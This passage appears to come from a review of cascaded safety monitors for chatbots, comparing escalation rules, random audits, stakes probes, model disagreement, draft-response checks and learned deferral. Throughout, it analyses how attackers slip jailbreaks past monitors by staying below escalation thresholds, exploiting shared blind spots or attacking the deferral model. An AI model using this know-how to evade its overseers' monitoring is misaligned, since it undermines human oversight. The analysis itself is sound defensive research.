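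These error rates are for each classifier alone, at thresholds chosen for final decisions. In the cascade, the lower edge of the band could be below the probe's standalone threshold, and some of the missed attacks would then go to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues do not report how many, so the 42.5% can't be taken as the cascade's miss rate. Flash alone caught about four fifths of the rewritten attacks, but in a cascade it can only catch those whose probe scores fall inside the band.

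The rewritten attacks are also only a mild test against an attacker who adapts. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack once, using an instruction the researchers had optimised automatically. In an earlier experiment, the attacking model had up to ten turns and was told after each one whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. This worked no better than repeating the first turn ten times, so the researchers dropped the feedback. A person who learns more effectively from feedback could do better.

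Google has deployed probes against cyberattack misuse in Gemini, but the paper presents the cascade only as an experiment.

### Escalating on low confidence

In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report how much traffic an uncertainty rule escalates at very high confidence thresholds. Their first tier, a text classifier with 147 million parameters, keeps its verdict if its confidence reaches the threshold and otherwise passes the text to YuFeng-XGuard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. They tested the cascade on PolyGuard, a multilingual collection of prompts and chatbot responses.

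| Setting | Prompts escalated | F1 on prompts | Responses escalated | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tier alone | 0% | 66.2 | 0% | 49.1 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 43% | 77.4 | 35% | 65.0 |
| Threshold 0.99 | 62% | 81.1 | 58% | 70.2 |
| Second tier alone | 100% | 85.8 | 100% | 79.2 |

The confidence scores are crowded near the top. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 reduced the share of prompts the first tier settled from 57% to 38%, which sent another 19% of all prompts to the second tier. A small shift in the scores, for example after a change in traffic, could therefore greatly change the second tier's workload.

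Confidence helped somewhat in choosing which prompts to escalate. If F1 rose linearly with the share of prompts escalated, random escalation would score about 74.6 at 43% and 78.4 at 62%. The cascade scored nearly 3 points higher in both cases.

But the first tier was almost certainly overconfident, even in its most confident verdicts. On escalated prompts, the cascade gives the same verdict as the second tier, so the remaining F1 gap of 4.7 points must come from the 38% of prompts that the first tier settled with a confidence of 0.99 or more. If those verdicts had been right at least 99% of the time, their errors would have made up at most 0.38% of all prompts. Correcting so few errors could not raise F1 by 4.7 points unless fewer than about 6% of the prompts were harmful, which would be very unusual for a safety benchmark. Minko and colleagues leave a fuller analysis of calibration to future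 work.

Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, used the same kind of rule for Chinese questions about law and regulation, where harmless questions often contain alarming words. The first tier is a conventional classifier based on word frequencies, which runs on an ordinary processor. The second is a language model with 322 million parameters on a specialised AI chip. Chen tested several thresholds on 635 inputs, and the published percentages imply these error counts:

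| Confidence threshold | Inputs escalated | Harmless inputs flagged, of 238 | Violations missed, of 397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 6 | 12 |
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 6 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 0 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 0 | 9 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1 | 6 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 nearly doubled the number of escalations without catching another violation. At 0.90, the cascade missed three more violations than the second tier did alone. So there must have been at least three violations that the second tier would have caught but the first tier called harmless with at least 90% confidence. These counts are small, and they may be off, because Chen elsewhere reports lower accuracy for the first tier on the same inputs (95.6% instead of 97.2%).

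Chen tested a cascade live on 130 inputs with a threshold of 0.70. It escalated seven inputs and made one mistake. It averaged 41.6 milliseconds per input, while the second tier alone took 21.8. The first tier took 38.9 milliseconds, so no escalation rate could have made the cascade faster than running the second tier on everything. The cascade may still be worthwhile if time on the second tier's specialised chip is scarce.

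*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) builds a cascade inside a single classifier. The classifier starts as a linear probe, then adds terms for combinations of two activations, then three, and so on up to five. After each step, it stops if the harm probability is outside a chosen band. For example, if the band runs from 0.10 to 0.90 and the linear probe gives a logit of −1, or a probability of 0.27, the classifier continues. If the pair terms add 3, the logit becomes 2 and the probability 0.88, which is still inside the band. If the triple terms then add 1, the probability reaches 0.95 and the classifier stops with the verdict "harmful".

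On one Gemma model, this procedure often matched the full classifier while using only slightly more parameters per input than the linear probe. However, the full classifier's F1 was only 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe's on the test prompts from WildGuardMix, a large safety dataset, depending on the language model. Both scored roughly 10 to 13 points lower on those prompts than on the validation data, so changing the data affected F1 far more than adding terms did. All the steps also use the same activations. If an attack makes those activations resemble a harmless request's, the later terms may well fail too, even if the classifier reaches them.

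### A cascade without a confidence score

*When in Doubt, Cascade* (Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a cascade for detecting social bias in chatbots' answers. The first classifier often flagged answers that quoted a stereotype in order to reject it, so the cascade passes everything it labels biased to a second classifier, trained to distinguish using a stereotype from mentioning one. This is a suspicion rule because it escalates on the label alone, without measuring the first classifier's doubt.

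On 10,396 statements, half of them biased, the cascade's second classifier cut the share of harmless statements flagged from 82.4% to 32.7%. It also cleared some biased statements that the first had caught, which raised the share missed from 5.0% to 8.3%. Used alone, the second classifier would have flagged 36.6% of the harmless statements and missed 4.1% of the biased ones, about half as many as the cascade missed.

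The cascade also used nearly twice as much computation as the second classifier would have used alone, because both classifiers have 110 million parameters and the first one's error rates imply that it escalated about 89% of the statements. Ordinary text would probably cause fewer escalations, since Nagireddy and colleagues chose harmless statements that were especially easy to mistake for biased ones.

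### Scores and attackers

| Cascade | First tier | Signal | Rule | Share escalated | Test against attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2025 | Probe | Harm score | Suspicion | Varied | Saved and generated attacks |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, first cascade | Small language model | Harm score | Suspicion | About 10% of traffic | Paid red-teamers attacked the whole system |
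| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, production | Probe | Harm score | Suspicion | 5.5% of traffic | Paid red-teamers attacked the whole system |
| Kramár and colleagues | Probe | Harm score | Uncertainty | 3% or 8% of test inputs | Automated attacks, results only for each tier alone |
| Oldfield and colleagues | Linear part of a larger probe | Harm score | Uncertainty | Varied | Fixed dataset |
| Minko and colleagues | Small text classifier | Confidence in the verdict | Uncertainty | 43% or 62% of test prompts | Fixed dataset |
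| Chen | Word-frequency classifier | Confidence in the verdict | Uncertainty | 5% in the live test | Fixed dataset |
| Nagireddy and colleagues | Small text classifier | Label only | Suspicion | About 89% of test inputs | Fixed dataset |

The escalation rates can't be compared directly, because Anthropic measured its rates on real traffic, where attacks are rare, and the others used test sets with many harmful or deliberately confusing inputs.

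A harm score and confidence in a verdict are also closely related. Chen, for example, derives confidence directly from the harm probability, without a separate model to estimate whether the verdict is right. An attack that the classifier scores as clearly harmless isn't escalated under either rule. Anthropic's cascades have the strongest results, but their advantage can't be credited to the suspicion rule alone, because Anthropic also set the first cascade's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests and, in the production system, combined the scores of both tiers.

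Even Anthropic's tests don't measure how easily an attacker can stay below the escalation threshold. The red-teamers tried to get forbidden answers from the whole system, so a successful attack could have either avoided escalation or passed the second check. Cunningham and colleagues don't report which happened in the one high-risk attack on the production system, so the result doesn't show which tier most needs improving. Comparing the probe's highest score in each red-teaming attempt with the threshold would show how often attackers avoided escalation.

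## Ways to trigger escalation without the first model's confidence

When the first model confidently lets an attack through, the mistake can't be seen in its confidence score. An operator who wants to catch or even count such attacks needs a trigger for escalation that doesn't depend on that score.

### Random audits

In a random audit, the system sends the second tier a fixed share of the exchanges that the first tier passed. It selects them regardless of content, so an attacker can't lower the chance of an audit by changing the wording.

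Take the monitor that checks 1,000,000 exchanges and, with an escalation recall of 10%, leaves 90 of the 100 harmful ones unescalated. About 950,000 exchanges go unescalated, so a 1% audit costs about 9,500 reviews and adds 19% to the second tier's workload. If the reviewer catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it sees, the chance of finding at least one miss is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.95)^{90} \approx 58\%$$

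On average, the audit finds fewer than one of the 90 misses (0.86), so it prevents almost none of them, even if it runs before the user gets the reply.

The audit is much more useful as a measurement. If the million exchanges are one day's traffic, it would find about 26 misses in 30 days. Dividing by 0.0095 gives an estimate of about 2,700 misses in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,800 to 4,000. That is imprecise, but it is enough to detect the fall in escalation recall from 90% to 10% that barely changed the second tier's workload. An operator could investigate whenever the audit confirms at least three misses in a week, which would happen in about 3% of weeks at 90% recall and about 94% at 10% recall.

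The operator has to confirm the reported misses because false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. In this audit, a reviewer that wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 1,000 would raise more than nine false alarms a day and find fewer than one real miss. The audit also can't count attacks that the reviewer fails to recognise.

An attacker can simply accept the risk, which is about 1 in 105 for each harmful exchange that the first tier passes. Whether that risk deters anyone is a question for the theory of inspection games, which models an inspector with limited resources and someone who may gain by breaking a rule. In the version in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), a violator who escapes gains *l*, and one who is caught pays a fine *f*. If inspections happen with probability *q* and detect a violation with probability λ, breaking the rule pays on average when

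$$(1 - \lambda q)\,l > \lambda q f$$

For the 1% audit, λ*q* is 0.0095, so the fine would have to be more than about 104 times the gain to deter a single attempt. Losing an account is a much smaller penalty for someone who can open another. Audits deter sustained misuse more, because someone who gets 100 harmful exchanges past the first tier from one account has about a 62% chance that the audit finds at least one.

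The game has no stable outcome in which nobody breaks the rule. If nobody did, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, and the other side would then gain by breaking the rule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a solution for an inspector with a limited number of visits. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. This supports fixing a monitor's audit rate in advance and maintaining it when audits find nothing. It also supports auditing a fixed share of traffic rather than a daily quota, which could run out before the day ends.

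The timing of oversight also matters. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses inspections that must detect a violation within a "critical time" to achieve their purpose. If a chatbot's reply contains dangerous instructions, the critical time ends when the user reads them. An audit the next morning is too late to prevent that, but it can still lead to a ban or a better first tier.

### Escalating by what could go wrong

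A stakes-based trigger escalates an input when a wrong verdict could do serious damage, even if the first tier considers one unlikely. The cost rule for escalation already allows for this. In the earlier example, a missed attack cost 10,000 units, so escalation was worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeded about one in 7,900. If a missed attack cost only 100 units, that threshold would rise to about one in 79. A request with a 0.5% probability of harm would therefore be worth escalating if it concerned weapons (10,000 units), but not if the worst outcome were a spam email (100 units).

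McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to detect high stakes, not harmful intent. A patient's question about a medicine, for example, is high-stakes but legitimate.

GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in four languages and in various tones and lengths. The test data came from six other collections, including medical records, posts about mental health, conversations in which a model uses software tools, and prompts from people testing chatbots for weaknesses. GPT-4o also labelled these. The researchers dropped the ambiguous cases and balanced the rest, leaving 6,461 test items, half of them high-stakes.

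The probe on Llama-3.3-70B ranked high-stakes conversations above low-stakes ones with an average AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.929 when the researchers prompted the same model to judge the stakes. A probe on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.887. The probes would probably perform worse on real traffic, which contains the ambiguous cases that the test left out. However, adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it noticeably. Like other probes, this one adds almost no computation.

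At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe found 43% of high-stakes conversations. If it also flagged 43% of the 90 missed attacks in the example, the second tier would receive 39 of them and catch about 37, compared with fewer than one in the audit. But the probe would also escalate legitimate high-stakes conversations. If these made up 5% of the unescalated traffic, there would be about 29,000 reviews in total, three times as many as in the audit.

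The 43% figure is also optimistic for attacks that have already fooled one classifier. McKenzie and colleagues tried about 100 hand-written cases and found that superficial wording could raise or lower the probe's score. For instance, the probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an "emergency exit" as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". On the mental-health posts, the probe did worse than nearly all the language models, and the researchers don't know why.

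An attacker who can make a request look harmless may also be able to make it look trivial. But an operator knows whether an AI agent can send money, delete files or contact strangers, and could escalate those actions however innocent the request sounds. This would work only where harm requires such an action, so it would miss a dangerous answer in an ordinary chat.

### Disagreement between models

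If two models give different verdicts on the same input, at least one is wrong, however confident they both are. Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, put a small group of models in each tier and escalate when too small a share of the group agrees. The method needs no training and can work from the models' answers alone, although the operator needs a small sample to set the required share.

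Running several models costs more than running one. Suppose the first tier has *k* models, each costing a fraction γ of the strong model, and escalates a share *d* of inputs. As a fraction of the cost of using the strong model for everything, the cascade costs

$$k^{1-\rho}\,\gamma + d$$

where ρ is 0 if the models run one after another and 1 if they run side by side at no extra cost. Three models that each cost a fiftieth as much as the strong one, run in sequence with 10% escalation, cost 0.16. If each costs a fifth as much, the total is 0.70 and most of the saving is gone.

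On ordinary image and text tasks, these cascades were usually one or two percentage points more accurate than the best single model using the same amount of computation. In tests with rented language models, they matched the accuracy of more elaborate cascades for 4% to 50% of the price.

Kolawole and colleagues prove that the cascade's error rate exceeds the strong model's by at most ε if the first tier accepts a wrong answer on at most a fraction ε of inputs. They acknowledge that no threshold may achieve this for a given group of models. They also reason that manipulated inputs that cause confident mistakes must be rare in many settings, because confidence rules work well in practice, but a safety monitor can't rely on that. Like Shen's certificate, the condition limits only the average error rate, which can be tiny even if the group lets every attack through.

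Disagreement between models is a better trigger for escalation when the models make different mistakes. Say three models each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.2³ = 0.8% of attacks, and the system blocks or escalates the rest. But if the same 10% of attacks fool all three models and their other misses are independent, all three miss just over 10%. Adding a fourth or fifth model that also misses those attacks can't bring the share below 10%.

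Models often share blind spots. In Lee and colleagues' test, Llama-Guard-3-8B would have caught fewer than a quarter of the harmful responses that a smaller Llama Guard model missed. Attacks written against one developer's model often work on another's too. An attacker who knows about the group of models can also test a request against several public models before sending it.

Disagreement between runs of a single model can also trigger escalation. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) studied models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. They ran each judge up to five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. If these "simulated annotators" disagree, confidence is low and the case goes to a stronger judge. For Mistral-7B on one set of chatbot answers, this method detected errors with an AUROC of 0.632,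 compared with 0.490 for stated confidence and 0.457 for token probability.

The cascade comes with a guarantee. For a chosen error limit α,

$$P(\text{verdict matches the human majority} \mid \text{a judge gives a verdict}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

holds with a chosen probability, 90% in the experiments. To set the threshold, the method starts with the strictest value and lowers it step by step. At each step, it computes an upper limit on the error rate from about 500 labelled examples, much as Shen does. Because it stops at the first value that exceeds α, it doesn't have to divide the permitted 10% chance of failure among all the thresholds it tries.

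On real chatbot conversations, the cascade met its target of 85% agreement in 91% of 1,000 trials. It judged 63.2% of the cases, and GPT-4 handled only 17.5% of those. No judge was confident enough to decide the remaining 36.8% of cases. A monitor would have to block those inputs, pass them or send them to a person for review.

The simulated annotators contributed little to that coverage. With one run per judge instead of five, the cascade still decided 60.9% of cases and cost less than a quarter as much.

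The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a modest change by calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and judging answers from another, and the guarantee still held in more than 90% of trials. But none of those chatbots was trying to mislead the judge, so the result doesn't extend to an attacker who is.

### Judging a response as well as a prompt

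A prompt can look innocent even when the answer to it is plainly harmful. Checking the answer gives the monitor more evidence, but the main model has to write it first. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) used much smaller models to get that evidence sooner. Their method relies on attacks transferring between models, which also makes disagreement a weaker trigger. If an attack on a large model also works on a tiny one, the tiny model's answer can reveal the attack.

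In the main tests, a draft model with 125 or 135 million parameters wrote 20 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, then judged the prompt together with each draft. The system blocked the prompt if more than 15% of the drafts (at least four) were judged unsafe.

With the 125-million-parameter model, this reduced the share of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with showing Llama Guard 2 only the prompt. Misses fell by 57% for one of the two kinds of automated attack and by 7.7% for the other. The first kind transferred to some small models up to 88% of the time, while the second mostly transferred less than 20% of the time.

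The drafts reduced misses by an average of 17.4% compared with checking the main model's real answer, but the standard deviation was 44.7 points. Because no reduction can exceed 100%, a spread that wide around such a low average means the drafts increased misses in at least one setting.

Rejecting an attack took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds with drafts and 0.3 to 0.4 seconds with the prompt alone. Waiting for the real answer took up to 334 seconds with the slowest main model. The system accepted 98% of ordinary instructions, the same as the guard model without drafts. In a cascade, the other 2% would go to the second tier instead of being refused, so an operator could tolerate more false alarms and escalate after fewer than four unsafe drafts. Cai and colleagues found lower thresholds missed fewer attacks but flagged more harmless prompts.

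They argue that an attacker would struggle to write a prompt that works on the main model but not on the draft model, partly because the two models tokenize text differently. They did not test this. A tiny model may also produce harmless drafts only because it can't follow a complicated request that a large one can carry out.

### Learned deferral

Another option is to train a separate model to decide which inputs to escalate. It can learn from cases where the first tier was wrong and the second right, as Lee and colleagues' small network did. Collecting these cases requires correct labels and verdicts from both tiers on the same inputs. If the operator replaces either tier, the training data may no longer describe the system.

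The deferral model is also a classifier that an attacker can target. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, tested this with a model that assigns each picture to one of several classifiers, one of them deliberately weak. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100, a standard test with 100 categories of picture:

| Deferral model | Ordinary pictures | Attack that disrupts the assignment | Attack that sends pictures to the weak classifier |
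|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Robust training | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

The analysis holds the classifiers' predictions fixed, so the damage comes from sending pictures to the wrong classifier. In a real monitor, the manipulated input could also mislead the classifiers.

Robust training penalises a deferral model whose choices change too easily. Let *r*(*x*, *j*) be the score it gives classifier *j* for input *x*, and let Δ(*x*, *j*) be the list of differences between that score and the scores of all the other classifiers. To the usual training loss for each *j*, the method adds

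$$\nu \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \gamma} \bigl\|\Delta(x', j) - \Delta(x, j)\bigr\|$$

This is a weight ν times the largest change in the differences that an attacker could cause by altering the input by at most γ. If small alterations can't change the differences much, they rarely change which classifier scores highest.

The protection cost 5.8 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures. Judged by overall accuracy, the robust version is better only if the disruptive attack affects more than about 15% of inputs:

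$$\frac{72.8 - 67.0}{(72.8 - 67.0) + (49.8 - 17.2)} \approx 0.15$$

A monitor for rare attacks would never reach that share, but the loss might still be acceptable because a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary review. The loss was much smaller in two other tests. When predicting house prices, both versions had the same error on ordinary data, and the robust version's error barely rose under attack. In object detection, robust training lowered the score on ordinary pictures from 44.4 to 43.9 but raised it under attack from 9.7 to 39.0.

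Montreuil and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, minimising their training loss brings the deferral model close to the best that is possible under attack. Even the best possible model may not be good enough, and attacks may still succeed. The method needs a measure of how far an attacker can alter an input, which is as hard to define for text here as it was for Tramèr's theorem.

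### Confidence as one signal among several

None of these triggers requires an operator to discard the first tier's score. The question is how much influence it should have.

One way is to merge the signals into a single score. Suppose the first tier gives an attack a harm probability of 0.1%, while a second signal, such as a check of draft responses, gives it 90%. The log-odds are −6.9 and 2.2, and their average is −2.4, a probability of about 9%. A system that escalates above 10% would let the attack through because the first tier's extremely confident mistake outweighs the correct second signal.

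The alternative is to escalate when any signal crosses its own threshold. The first tier's score can then add escalations but can't cancel one, and an attacker has to get past every trigger with the same input. This means more reviews, because each trigger adds false alarms.

Combining scores often works well on ordinary inputs. McKenzie and colleagues compared three ways to combine the probe's score with a language model's after escalation: averaging them, taking the higher one, and using only the language model's. Averaging most consistently did best. But averaging is weakest when an attacker tries to push one score down, and their data contained no such attackers.

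Researchers have measured several combinations:

| Signals | How they combine | Result | Test against attackers who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes probe and language model (McKenzie and colleagues) | Average score for escalated conversations | Usually a better ranking than the language model alone at the same cost | None |
| Attack probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash (Kramár and colleagues) | Flash decides when the probe is unsure | Lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost | Automated attacks on each tier, not on the cascade |
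| Probe and second-tier classifier (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) | Weighted sum of logits | Stopped more saved attacks than either alone | Paid red-teamers attacked the whole system |
| Draft responses and Llama Guard 2 (Cai and colleagues) | Share of drafts that the guard calls unsafe | 32.4% fewer misses than with the prompt alone | None |

Three of the four use a probe's score, and none includes a random audit or requires unlike models to agree. They also don't report the share of the first tier's misses that the added trigger would escalate, which is the figure that matters most when adding one. The trigger's recall on all attacks is a poor substitute for that figure. If the first tier escalates 90 of 100 attacks, a second trigger that finds 60 of the 100 on its own could catch all ten misses or none of them.
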